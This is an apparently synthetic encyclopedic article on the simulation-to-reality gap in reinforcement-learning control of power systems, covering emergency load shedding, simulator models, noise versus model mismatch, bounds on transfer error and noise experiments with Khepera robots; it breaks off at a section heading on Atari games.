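# The simulation-to-reality gap in reinforcement-learning control of power systems

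## How a power-grid controller is trained in a simulator

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a control rule by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a score for what follows, and adjusts the rule to make high scores more likely. Researchers have applied it to power systems to hold voltage and frequency within limits, schedule generators and storage, and cut demand in an emergency. Training takes place almost entirely in computer models of the grid. A controller that scores well in a model may do worse on the real grid, and this difference in performance is called the simulation-to-reality gap.

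### Emergency load shedding as a learning problem

Load shedding means disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) describes the physical action as tripping a breaker, which cuts power to a community. One emergency that requires load shedding is fault-induced delayed voltage recovery. A short circuit lowers the voltage for a fraction of a second, air-conditioner motors stall, and the stalled motors keep the voltage low for several seconds after the fault has cleared. Conventional relays shed load in fixed steps wherever the local voltage drops below a threshold. They do not coordinate between substations, so they can cut more load than necessary.

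Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for this emergency on a modified IEEE 39-bus system, a standard test network. (A bus is a node where lines, generators and loads meet.) The system's state is everything that determines what happens next, including rotor angles and speeds, voltages, and the condition of the motors. The controller receives only part of this state, as eleven measurements of the voltages at and near the three buses it controls and the fraction of load still connected there. Because one snapshot doesn't show whether a voltage is rising or falling, the controller receives the last ten snapshots together. Every 0.1 s it chooses one of eight combinations of actions, either doing nothing or shedding 20% of the initial load at each of the three buses. The policy, which is the rule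 that turns measurements into actions, is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units each.

The reward is the score for each step. It follows a voltage-recovery standard that requires at least 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 of nominal voltage within 0.33, 0.5 and 1.5 s of the end of the fault. Engineers write such fractions of a reference value as "per unit". The reward is −1000 if any monitored voltage is still below 0.95 per unit after four seconds, and otherwise

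r = 260 ΣΔV − 150 ΣΔP − 3u

where ΔV is the shortfall below the threshold in force at that moment (zero or negative), ΔP is the load shed, and u penalises an attempt to shed load at a bus that has none left. A bus that sits 0.05 per unit too low costs 13 points per step, and shedding 0.1 per unit of load costs 15. The weights therefore settle how much disconnection a faster recovery is worth, and Huang and colleagues tuned them by hand.

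An episode is one run of the simulation from start to finish. Here, each episode begins in normal operation, and at 1.0 s a short circuit occurs at bus 4, 15 or 21 for 0, 0.05 or 0.08 s. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards weighted a little less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The controller starts with random actions and gradually shifts towards those that have led to higher returns. Training this controller took 1.2 million actions and 21 hours on a workstation.

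### Why training stays off the live grid

No operator could allow a controller to train this way on a real grid. At 0.1 s per action, 1.2 million actions take 33 hours of grid operation. If a training episode lasts about eight seconds, as the test events did, that is some 15,000 episodes. Two thirds of them include a short circuit, and in the early ones the controller disconnects customers at random. In *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hossain, Yin and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that the grid is safety-critical and that the effects of trial and error on it are very costly.

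Severe faults are rare, so a controller trained only on observations of the real grid would encounter few of the events it is meant to handle. A simulator can produce these faults on demand, which Huang and colleagues count as an advantage of the method.

### What a grid simulator computes

A simulation over time has two layers, as Lara, Henriquez-Auba and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Power Systems Time-domain Simulation Methods and Models*, set out: a system model, made of equations for the physics and the controls, and an algorithm that steps those equations forward. Huang and colleagues write the model as

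dx/dt = f(x, y, d, a)  and  0 = g(x, y, d, a)

Here x contains quantities that take time to change, such as rotor speeds, y contains the bus voltages, d is the disturbance and a is the control action. The second equation links generators, lines and loads, and must hold at every instant.

The best-known part of f is the swing equation, which governs frequency. The spinning rotors of generators store kinetic energy. The inertia constant H is that energy at normal speed divided by rated power, so its unit is the second. If the generators receive less mechanical power than the network draws from them, the difference comes out of the rotors and they slow down. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, which brings in a factor of two, and the result is

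df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2H)

where f0 is the nominal frequency and ΔP is the power surplus as a fraction of rated power. Suppose a 50 Hz grid loses a tenth of its generation. With H = 5 s, the frequency starts to fall at 0.5 Hz per second. With H = 2.5 s it falls at 1 Hz per second, and a controller that acts every 0.1 s has ten decisions instead of twenty before the frequency reaches 49 Hz. (This holds for the first moments only, before governors and loads respond.) A simulator with the wrong H is therefore wrong about how much time there is.

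Generator models include a voltage regulator and a governor, which adjusts the turbine. Load models are cruder because one equation represents thousands of appliances. A common choice is a constant admittance, or equivalently a constant impedance, whose power draw varies with the square of the voltage, so at 0.9 per unit it draws 81% of its normal power. Huang and colleagues modeled the load as half constant impedance and half air-conditioner motors, which can stall. The choice of load model determines whether delayed voltage recovery can occur in the simulator.

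The stepping algorithm then advances all the variables in small time steps. In its simplest form, it calculates the next frequency by adding df/dt times the step length to the current frequency. Huang and colleagues used steps of 2 ms, so the simulator advances fifty times between controller actions. Stepping introduces small errors of its own and also determines the computing time. *PowerSimulationsDynamics.jl* (2023), which describes an open-source simulator, reports a detailed 144-bus run that took 2,665 s with one solver and 69 s with another. On a single processor core, fifteen thousand such runs would take twelve days with the faster solver and more than a year with the slower one.

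### Power flow, phasor and electromagnetic transient simulation

Grid models come in three broad kinds, which differ in how much they leave out. A steady-state power flow leaves out time. It solves for the voltages and line loadings at which supply and demand balance, so it can show that a line would overload, but not whether the grid would settle at that operating point or oscillate around it. Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, point out that the controllers in the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions mostly worked on overloads and did not assess stability. Their controller also moves between power-flow solutions, but at each one they linearise a dynamic model and reward the controller for better damping of the slowest-decaying oscillation.

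Phasor simulation models the grid over time, representing each alternating voltage by its magnitude and angle and leaving out the waveform. It treats the network as moving instantly from one steady state to the next, while generators and controls follow their differential equations. This has long been the main tool for system-wide studies, and Huang and colleagues use equations of this type. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation computes the waveforms in all three phases, including the fast behaviour of the lines and, where needed, the switching inside power converters.

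Phasor simulation was easier to justify when nearly all power came from large spinning machines, whose physics is slow. The behavior of inverter-based resources (solar, wind and battery plants that connect through power electronics) depends largely on their control software, some of which acts as fast as the electrical transients that a phasor model omits. Lara and colleagues note that an engineering standard specifies how detailed a generator model should be for a given study, but that nothing comparable existed for grids dominated by inverters. One compromise is to use phasor simulation for as many disturbances as it can safely handle. *Zero-inertia Systems* (2020) derives conditions on the control settings of certain converters under which phasor simulation is acceptable.

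### Defining the gap

Let J_sim(π) be the expected return of a policy π in the simulator and J_real(π) its expected return on the real system. The simulation-to-reality gap of the policy is

G(π) = J_sim(π) − J_real(π)

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) uses this signed form and requires the same performance measure in the simulator and on the grid. A policy that averages −1,200 in the simulator and −3,000 on the grid has a gap of 1,800. The positive sign means the simulator overstated the policy's performance.

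Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call the absolute value of G the performance gap and reserve "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments. The distinction is useful because a policy can transfer well even when the model is badly wrong about something the policy never encounters. They define the aim of transfer as minimizing the performance gap. Taken literally, this is too weak, because a policy that fails equally in both environments has a gap of zero, so G is meaningful only alongside J_real.

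Da and colleagues sort the causes by the parts of the learning problem, and each has a counterpart on the grid.

A simulator can give the controller the exact rate of change of frequency, df/dt. On a real grid, a device has to estimate it from a distorted voltage wave, and Gutiérrez-Florensa, Sanniti and colleagues (2025) report in *Theoretical and Experimental Limitations of RoCoF Estimation* that no standard method exists. European grid operators recommend averaging over 500 ms, a delay of five decisions for a controller that acts every 0.1 s. In a recording that the Italian operator Terna made while energising a transformer, the conventional 500 ms estimate exceeded 1 Hz per second, a level that can already count as critical. An estimate that skipped the moments when the voltage was not properly periodic stayed within the limits. A policy trained only on exact values might well have shed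 load in response to the conventional estimate.

The actions available in the simulator also differ from those on a real grid. Hossain and colleagues let their controller shed anywhere from 0 to 20% of a bus's load at each step. A real breaker disconnects everything downstream of it, so a command to shed 7% would disconnect the available block of customers closest to that amount, after a delay.

The simulator's dynamics differ from the real grid's when the same state and action lead to different next states in the two. A wrong inertia constant or a load model without motors causes this difference.

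Finally, the reward can omit something the operator cares about. Huang and colleagues' formula penalizes low voltages but not high ones. Yet fast voltage increases contributed to power plants disconnecting across the peninsula in the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, according to Papadopoulos and colleagues' account of the expert panel's investigation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) adds a safety term with an upper voltage limit, though a generous one of 1.5 per unit. Such an omission does not show up in G if engineers compute both returns with the training reward.

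### Noise and mismatch

A deterministic simulator always gives the same outcome for the same start and the same actions. Pigott, Baker and colleagues, in *Dymola-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Real-time Generator Set-point Optimization*, write this as x(t+1) = h(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state, u is the action and h is the simulator. Treating such a simulator as exact means assuming that nothing random happens on the grid and that h is the rule the grid follows. Either assumption can fail without the other, though people often conflate them.

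A simple example shows how model mismatch, a systematic difference between simulator and reality, differs from random variation. The review *Reinforcement Learning Model-Based and Model-Free Paradigms for Optimal Control Problems* (2024) describes a generator, a load and a storage device. The storage device holds 5 joules, the load takes 3 watts and the generator produces 6 watts for one second, so the device ends up with 8 joules. If the load fluctuates randomly around 3 watts, individual results vary but still average 8 joules. If the load is steady but the real device loses a tenth of the energy flowing into it, the result is 7.7 joules every time, and averaging repeated runs doesn't remove the error. A simulator that ignores this loss but includes random load fluctuations can produce results that look realistic, but they will average 8 joules instead of 7.7.

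Grid studies often randomize the disturbances in training but keep the simulated physics fixed. Papadopoulos and colleagues generated 60,000 training episodes on a nine-bus network, in which each load varies randomly from step to step and sometimes jumps by about half its nominal value. The generators, lines and loads follow the same equations with the same parameters in every episode, and the loads are modeled as constant admittances, so the policy never encounters a stalling motor. The researchers chose the settings for the random variation empirically because they had no representative records of real load deviations. Huang and colleagues vary their episodes less. They choose each fault at random from three locations and three durations, but one duration is zero, which means no fault, so there are only seven different cases. The fault and the controller's actions then determine the rest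 of the episode.

Mismatch takes two forms. A parameter error is a wrong number in the right equation, such as H = 5 s for a grid where it is 4 s. A structural error is a component, control or protection device that is missing or has the wrong equation. Pigott and colleagues encountered a structural error in the slack bus, an idealised source that makes up any imbalance in the network. Without inertia, it responds without limit, which no real plant can do, so a controller can balance the grid most easily by relying on it. They gave the slack bus an inertia constant of 1 s to discourage this. One of their two trained controllers still turned the ordinary generators well down and left the slack bus to make up the difference, and they suspected that 1 s was too low.

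Parameter error and structural error are not always easy to tell apart. Huang and colleagues remark that their motor model stands for a large population of air conditioners, so there may be no single true value for the voltage at which "the" motor stalls. They tested their policy with that voltage and the associated stalling time both raised by 10%. The policy outscored a conventional optimiser in 57% of the scenarios with the original values and in 91% with the altered ones. The optimiser was still planning with the old values, so the increase may reflect its poorer performance as much as the policy's resilience. The test covered only parameter error, since the equations stayed the same. Structural error is harder to imitate by changing parameter values. Recorded disturbances have exposed errors in working grid models, and domain randomisation, which trains a policy on many versions of a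 simulator with randomly drawn parameter values, can cover some of them, but it cannot make a constant-admittance load stall, whatever values are drawn.

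## Why a noise-free simulator can reward fragile controllers

A policy can be optimal in a deterministic simulator and still depend on details that the real grid doesn't reproduce. This happens for several mathematical reasons, and a load-shedding problem small enough to solve by hand illustrates most of them.

### A load-shedding problem with two answers

Suppose a 60 Hz grid with an inertia constant of 5 s suddenly loses 0.1 per unit of generation. Without governor action or damping, the swing equation gives a fall of 60 × 0.1 / (2 × 5) = 0.6 Hz per second. The controller can shed 0.1 per unit of load once, which restores the balance and stops the fall. It earns one point for each second before the load disconnects. If frequency drops below the 59.4 Hz limit, the controller receives a penalty far larger than anything it could earn by waiting.

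Frequency reaches the limit after exactly 1.0 s, so the best possible score is one point. Two simple policies achieve it. The first is a timer that sheds the load 1.0 s after the loss, whatever the frequency is. This is open-loop control, which follows a fixed schedule. The second sheds the load when the measured frequency reaches 59.4 Hz. This is closed-loop control, or feedback, which acts on measurements. In the simulator, both policies shed the same load at the same moment, so they get the same score.

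Suppose the real grid has H = 4 s, so frequency falls at 0.75 Hz per second. With the timer, frequency drops to 59.25 Hz. The trigger acts after 0.8 s and holds the limit. If the breakers also take 0.1 s to open, frequency falls another 0.075 Hz after the trigger's command and ends at 59.325 Hz, so the trigger fails too. It would need a threshold of 59.475 Hz to hold the limit.

| Policy | H = 5 s, no delay (simulator) | H = 4 s, no delay | H = 4 s, 0.1 s delay |
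|---|---|---|---|
| Timer at 1.0 s | 59.40 Hz, 1.00 point | 59.25 Hz, fails | 59.175 Hz, fails |
| Trigger at 59.4 Hz | 59.40 Hz, 1.00 point | 59.40 Hz, 0.80 points | 59.325 Hz, fails |
| Trigger at 59.475 Hz | 59.475 Hz, 0.875 points | 59.475 Hz, 0.70 points | 59.40 Hz, 0.80 points |

Only the trigger at 59.475 Hz survives all three cases, and it has the lowest score in the simulator.

### Why a fixed schedule can score as well as feedback

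In any deterministic problem, a fixed schedule of actions can match the score of a feedback policy, as the timer matches the trigger. Bertsekas (2019) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* that the starting state and the list of actions in such a problem determine the whole trajectory and its cost. If a feedback policy's actions are recorded during one simulator run and replayed from the same starting state, they therefore produce the same trajectory and score. No feedback policy can beat the best schedule, so training based only on scores does not favor feedback.

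Schedules are also easier to find. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2024) points out that a schedule needs one action per time step, whereas a feedback policy needs one for every state the system could be in. The paper trains fixed action sequences to swing a pendulum upright. These sequences use no measurements and work perfectly as long as nothing disturbs the pendulum.

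The best fixed schedule and the best feedback policy earn the same in a noise-free simulator, but the feedback policy can earn more when outcomes are random. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two decisions, each "up" or "down". Going down first always earns 20. Going up first leads at random to one of two states. The second move must be up in one state and down in the other to earn 30, and the wrong move earns nothing. A schedule that starts with up fixes the second move before the state is known and averages 15, so the best schedule starts with down and earns 20. A feedback policy goes up, observes the state, and earns 30 every time.

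The same split appears in the textbook problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) compares a schedule with a feedback controller and finds that both multiply a state by the same gain. The feedback controller uses a state estimate that it updates with measurements, while the schedule uses the average state predicted at the start. If there is no noise and the starting state is known, the estimate and the prediction are identical at every step.

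None of this proves that training will produce a timer, only that training does not discourage one. Varied starting conditions do discourage one to some extent. If the loss can occur at any frequency between 59.8 and 60.2 Hz, a timer set to 1.0 s lets frequency fall to 59.2 Hz from the lowest start and sheds load needlessly early from the highest, while the trigger is optimal from every start. But a few variations may not be enough. The simulator of Huang and colleagues, described above, had seven distinct fault cases, so a policy could in principle identify the case and replay one of seven memorised schedules. A neural network that receives measurements may do this without anyone noticing, because when the path never varies, each voltage reading also indicates how much time has passed.

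Most training methods also try random actions to explore, which pushes the system off its usual path and makes feedback somewhat useful. Researchers have examined how much this helps by adding noise to Atari games and simulated robots.

### Selection favours the model's errors

A schedule fails because it doesn't respond to surprises, but optimisation adds a different problem that also affects feedback policies. Suppose ten policies would all score 10 on the real grid, but each one's simulated score is independently 9 or 11 with equal probability. The simulated scores are right on average. But an engineer who picks the policy with the highest simulated score will almost certainly pick one that scores 11 in simulation and 10 on the real grid, because the chance that all ten score 9 in simulation is only 1 in 1,024.

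Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. Let θ be the policy's parameters, ξ the physical parameters of a system, J(θ, ξ) the expected return, and Ĵₙ(θ) the average return over n simulators with randomly drawn ξ. The bias is

b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0

where both maxima are over θ. The inequality takes two steps. Whatever simulators are drawn, the maximum of Ĵₙ is at least as large as Ĵₙ at any fixed θ, including the θ that is truly best. Averaging over the draws turns the right-hand side into that policy's true expected return. The chosen policy can't have a higher true expected return than the best policy. On average, therefore, its simulated score exceeds its real score by at least b.

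The expected optimum in simulation falls or stays the same as n increases, so the bias is largest when n = 1. This is the usual case, in which a policy is trained on a nominal model with a single set of equations and parameter values. Muratore and colleagues trained policies this way for two laboratory balancing rigs. The policies solved the task in simulation but succeeded in only two trials on one rig and none on the other. Their training included sensor noise, so noise alone did not make the policies robust to errors in the simulated physics.

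The inequality holds only on average, over simulators drawn from the same distribution as the real system. A particular simulator may be pessimistic, so the real score can exceed the simulated one. The inequality is also of little use for assessing the effect of a component missing from every simulator in the distribution. The mechanism can operate without random errors, though. One of Pigott and colleagues' controllers relied on an idealised slack bus, which was a fixed, structural error.

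Running the trials on the real system keeps a controller from exploiting a simulator's flaws, as a method from Eberhard and colleagues illustrates. It runs each trial on the real system and uses an approximate model only to estimate which direction to adjust the actions in. They prove that the method converges despite a certain amount of model error. A variant that also ran the trials inside the model was much less robust. A grid controller for emergencies has to train inside a model, as that variant did.

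### A hard limit leaves no margin

In the load-shedding problem, the score rises the longer the controller waits to shed load, until frequency reaches 59.4 Hz and the score collapses. In an exact simulator, the best policy therefore waits until exactly that limit. Shedding after 0.9 s instead of 1.0 s lowers the score by a tenth of a point and has no benefit, because the simulator never produces a case in which the margin is needed. This is true of both timers and triggers, so adding feedback doesn't solve the problem.

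The battery example in Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, isolates the effect of leaving out noise. The stored energy s must stay between 0 and 1 and follows

s(t+1) = s(t) + a(t) + w(t)

where a is the energy bought or sold, at most 0.25 per step, and w is a random imbalance in local consumption and production, between −0.05 and 0.05. Buying a unit costs twice what selling one earns, and leaving the permitted range carries a high penalty. The noise-free model drops w. It is exactly right on average, and Anand and colleagues solved both versions by dynamic programming, which computes the optimal policy directly, so imperfect training played no role.

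The two policies nevertheless differ significantly. In the noise-free version, selling down to s = 0 is profitable because energy left in the battery earns nothing. On the real battery, a policy that aims for zero ends up below it whenever w is negative, which is half the time. Aiming for 0.05 would avoid every violation.

Hard limits are a problem only if the reward pushes the policy towards them. Rewards for emergency control tend to do this, whereas a reward that penalises any deviation from a set-point pushes the policy towards the middle of the permitted range. In Huang and colleagues' reward, a bus voltage of 0.951 per unit scores the same as 0.99 once the threshold is 0.95, while every further disconnection of load lowers the score. An exactly optimal policy would therefore shed just enough load to clear the threshold. Their controller sheds load in blocks of 20%, which may leave some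 margin by accident.

### How a small model error grows

How far apart the simulated and real scores can be depends on how wrong the simulator is at each step. The simulation lemma is the standard result linking the two. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a version of it, after Kearns and Singh, for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V_sim(π) − V_real(π)| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² × E[TV(T_sim, T_real)]

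V is the expected return, and γ is the discount factor, which weights each reward less than the one before. T_sim and T_real are the probability distributions of the next state, given the present state and action. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, and ranges from 0 to 1. E is the average over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator, so it excludes errors elsewhere.

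The lemma is useful when the simulator and the grid are both noisy and their distributions overlap. It gives no useful bound for two deterministic models that predict different next states, however small the difference. If one predicts 59.400 Hz and the other 59.401 Hz, each assigns probability 1 to a value that has probability 0 under the other, so the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the second had predicted 50 Hz. With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is then 19,800, but the two scores can't differ by more than 1/(1 − γ) = 100, the maximum return in this setting.

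A useful bound needs a distance that distinguishes a near miss from a large one. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recommends the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two single points, it is the distance between them, here 0.001 Hz. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a version of the bound that uses this distance and requires the expected value of the next state to be Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the state. A hard limit violates this requirement. In the load-shedding problem, the value drops by the whole penalty between 59.400 and 59.399 Hz.

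For the trajectory itself, the argument is elementary. Suppose the simulator's error in a single step is at most ε, and the real system multiplies the distance between two neighbouring states by at most L per step. After one more step, the distance between the simulated and real trajectories is at most L times the old distance, plus ε. Starting from the same state, the error after t steps is therefore at most

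ε(1 + L + … + L^(t−1)) = ε(L^t − 1)/(L − 1)

With ε = 0.01 and t = 50 (five seconds of control at 0.1 s per action), the bound is about 11.6 for L = 1.1 and 0.1 for L = 0.9. If L = 1, the formula reduces to εt, or 0.5. The timer in the load-shedding problem is an example of this case. The wrong inertia constant causes an error of 0.015 Hz per 0.1 s step, so after ten steps the frequency is off by 0.15 Hz, the difference between 59.40 and 59.25 Hz.

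L depends on both the grid and the policy, so feedback can change it. Suppose a deviation x from the desired operating point follows x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t). Under a fixed schedule, u doesn't depend on x, so L = 1.1. Under the feedback rule u = −0.2x, the deviation follows x(t+1) = 0.9x(t), so L = 0.9. For the same one-step model error, the error bound after 50 steps is more than a hundred times smaller with feedback than with the fixed schedule.

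*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends this to returns. For two deterministic models with smooth rewards, its bound on the difference in return is proportional to ε/((1 − γ)(1 − γη)), where η corresponds to L in the learned model under the policy. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γη) is about 9 at η = 0.9 and 100 at η = 1. The bound no longer applies once η reaches 1/γ, or about 1.01.

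These results limit the error in evaluating a policy. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) extends them to choosing one. If the simulator's estimate of each policy's performance is off by at most g, the policy that performs best in the simulator is at most 2g worse in reality than the truly best policy, because the simulator may underestimate the truly best policy by g and overestimate the chosen one by g. Near a hard limit, g can be as large as the penalty, so the guarantee is weakest in the situations that emergency controllers are meant to handle.

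### Better prediction doesn't always mean a better policy

Fitting the simulator more closely to measurements reduces ε, but Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* that this can be the wrong target. Fitting minimises the average prediction error, so it treats an error of 0.05 Hz at 59.9 Hz the same as one at 59.42 Hz, though only the second can lead to a violation.

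A simulator does not have to be fully accurate to produce a policy that is optimal in reality. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The simulator's optimal policy is also optimal in reality if, and only if, the action with the highest Q is the same in both for every state. The Q values themselves can differ. The 2025 paper by Anand and colleagues gives a sufficient condition for this, which is that the true optimal value of the next state, averaged over its possible outcomes, differs between simulator and reality by the same constant for every state and action.

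A model fitted to the average outcome can fail this condition because the value of the average next state can differ from the average value over all possible next states. In the battery example, if the policy aims for s = 0, the average next state is 0, which is permitted, but half of the actual next states lie below 0 and incur the penalty. The noise-free model predicts the average state correctly but misses these penalties, so its estimate of the average value is badly wrong.

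However, a deterministic simulator need not produce a fragile controller. Anand and colleagues also prove that, under a technical condition, every random system has some deterministic model whose optimal policy is optimal for the real system. That model may look odd. The one they constructed for a version of the battery with a different reward was nonlinear, although the real battery is linear on average. In the load-shedding problem, a deterministic simulator with H = 4 s and a 0.1 s delay would lead to the trigger at 59.475 Hz. If the best estimate of H is 5 s, this simulator predicts less accurately than one using that estimate but yields a safer policy. Finding such a model generally requires the true optimal values, which the engineer doesn't have.

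The 2026 paper therefore adjusts the simulator's parameters to raise the policy's return in the real environment. An inner loop trains the policy in the simulator, and an outer loop makes the adjustments. Anand and colleagues tested this on a quadcopter that had to hover at a given point, with a second copy of the simulator standing in for reality. They initially set the mass to half its true value, and the resulting policy hovered in the wrong place. After the adjustment, the policy performed near-optimally, although the simulator's mass was still wrong. In the 2025 paper, a similar adjustment to a noise-free model of a house in Trondheim improved the control of its heat pumps by about 9%, again in simulation.

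The obstacle to using the method for grid emergencies is its outer loop, which needs returns from the real system. The method also can't make up for equations missing from the simulator. Anand and colleagues list this as a limitation, and add that the method finds only local optima.

A model that accurately predicts the average outcome gives the optimal policy if the dynamics are linear with additive noise, the cost is quadratic and there are no constraints. It gives a nearly optimal policy for smooth problems in which the controller holds a system near a set-point. Anand and colleagues expect trouble mainly in problems with economic objectives or abrupt changes in reward or dynamics. Holding a voltage steady during normal operation resembles the smooth set-point problems, but load shedding involves abrupt changes because of its thresholds and breakers.

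### When feedback tolerates a wrong model

There is a serious argument that noise-free training is less harmful than all this suggests. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and computes the best action for every state, including states that the optimal path never visits. So a deterministic model can yield a complete feedback law as well as a schedule. Wang, Parunandi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much such a law loses when the real system is noisy. They write its expected cost as a series in the noise level σ:

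J = J₀ + σ²J₁ + σ⁴J₂ + …

The cost of the optimal policy for the noisy system has the same J₀ and J₁. The two costs differ only from the σ⁴ term onwards, so halving the noise cuts the loss by a factor of about sixteen. In practice, Wang and colleagues plan a sequence of actions, apply a linear correction for deviations from the planned path, and replan when the deviations become large.

The proof assumes that the dynamics and costs are smooth and that the random disturbances are small and average zero. A battery at its lower limit doesn't meet the smoothness condition, so the example above doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover a wrong inertia constant, because that error pushes frequency in the same direction at every step.

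Feedback can nonetheless tolerate a good deal of parameter error, as the trigger did when H was 4 s instead of 5 s. Suppose the deviation x from before follows x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) in the real system, and the policy is u = −kx. Each step then multiplies the deviation by a − k, so it dies out as long as a − k lies between −1 and 1. If an engineer believes that a = 1.1 and chooses k = 0.6, the policy works for any true a between −0.4 and 1.6. This tolerance requires the controller to measure the right quantity and act on it promptly, and the system to stay clear of hard limits while it recovers.

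A structural error such as an unmodelled delay is harder to tolerate. If the simulator penalises only the deviation, the best choice for a = 1.1 is k = 1.1, which removes the deviation in one step and tolerates large errors in a. But if each action takes effect one step late, the deviation oscillates and grows by about 5% per step. With k = 0.6, which scores worse in the simulator, the deviation shrinks by about 23% per step despite the delay.

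## Experiments that switch simulator noise on and off

The load-shedding problem shows how a noise-free simulator can reward a fragile controller, but not how often this happens in practice. To find out, researchers have trained the same kind of controller with and without noise and compared the results. Most of these experiments use small robots or video games, where failures do little harm.

### A robot trained at three noise levels

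In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) worked with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. They built a simulator from measurements of the robot's motors and sensors and used it to evolve small neural networks as controllers. Like reinforcement learning, artificial evolution learns from scores. It tests a population of controllers (64 here), recombines and mutates the better ones, and discards the worse ones. One task was to drive fast and straight around an arena without hitting anything, and the other was to drive towards a lamp.

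Jakobi and colleagues evolved robot controllers in simulation with the noise set to zero, the level measured on the real robot, or double that level. They did five runs per level on each task, 30 in all, and then ran the evolved controllers on the robot. They gave each controller one mark out of ten for how well it behaved in simulation and another for how closely the robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

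| Task | Noise | Behaviour in simulation | Mean | Match with the robot | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | Zero | 5, 3, 4, 3, 5 | 4.0 | 8, 7, 5, 7, 4 | 6.2 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Measured | 8, 5, 4, 6, 7 | 6.0 | 8, 9, 7, 9, 7 | 8.0 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Doubled | 4, 8, 4, 5, 3 | 4.8 | 8, 8, 5, 6, 7 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | Zero | 6, 4, 6, 8, 8 | 6.4 | 4, 6, 8, 4, 6 | 5.6 |
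| Light seeking | Measured | 5, 8, 9, 7, 5 | 6.8 | 8, 6, 9, 6, 10 | 7.8 |
| Light seeking | Doubled | 7, 5, 3, 8, 6 | 5.8 | 2, 6, 7, 6, 6 | 5.4 |

Measured noise gave the best match on both tasks. The scores overlap, but chance is an unlikely explanation. Randomly shuffling the zero-noise and measured-noise match scores within each task gives measured noise a lead this large less than 1% of the time. The researchers scored the behaviour subjectively, so their expectations may have influenced the marks, which is a bigger concern than chance. Neither mark measures how well the robot did its task. One light-seeker scored only 5 for behaviour but a perfect 10 for match, because it was just as mediocre on the robot as in simulation.

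The individual failures are more informative than the averages. One obstacle-avoider evolved without noise turned exactly ninety degrees each time and so circled the simulated arena indefinitely. Its network was blind on one side, which didn't matter as long as every turn was exact. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it hit things. Starting each trial from a random position and orientation did not prevent this failure.

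Too much noise caused a different failure. One light-seeking robot used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, the sensors received too little light to drive both wheels forward. In the simulator, the doubled noise occasionally raised both readings at once, which moved the robot forward. The real robot, with less noise, jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

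Averaged over both tasks, the Khepera match score was 6.1 with doubled noise and 5.9 with none. These results don't support the idea that too much noise is safer than too little. The review *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007) says an earlier experiment had suggested this.

### Randomising what the simulator gets wrong

The extra noise was present in every trial, so the light-seeker could exploit it. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, therefore proposed changing the simulator between trials as well as adding noise within them. The designer lists and models the interactions that the task requires. Everything else in the simulator is filler with no reliable counterpart in reality, and it changes at random from trial to trial. A controller that relies on the filler will do well in some trials and badly in others,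 so evolution favours controllers that ignore it. The modelled interactions also vary, but only slightly, so that the controller tolerates errors in how they are modelled. The noise level should also change between trials.

Jakobi tested this on a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. A light shone from one side of the first corridor, and at the junction the robot had to turn towards that side. His simulator left out the junction and moved the robot from one straight corridor into the middle of another. Wherever the junction would have affected the infrared sensors, they returned high, low or random values, depending on the trial. Corridor widths varied from 13 to 23 cm, and random offsets to the wheel speeds made the robot veer.

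A controller evolved this way succeeded in all 60 trials on the real robot, including 20 in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in training. The simulator was about 300 lines of code and ran for about four hours, replacing 17 months of robot time. The result shows that the method can work, but Jakobi did not evolve a controller without the randomisation for comparison, so we can't tell how much the randomisation contributed.

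The hard part is finding the filler, which Jakobi acknowledged can be subtle. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) criticises him for giving no general method for choosing what to randomise or how. On a grid, a clear candidate for randomising would be the idealised slack bus that one of Pigott and colleagues' controllers exploited. Varying its response between episodes would keep a controller from relying on it. Domain randomisation applies the same idea to physical parameters.

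### Memorised action sequences in Atari games

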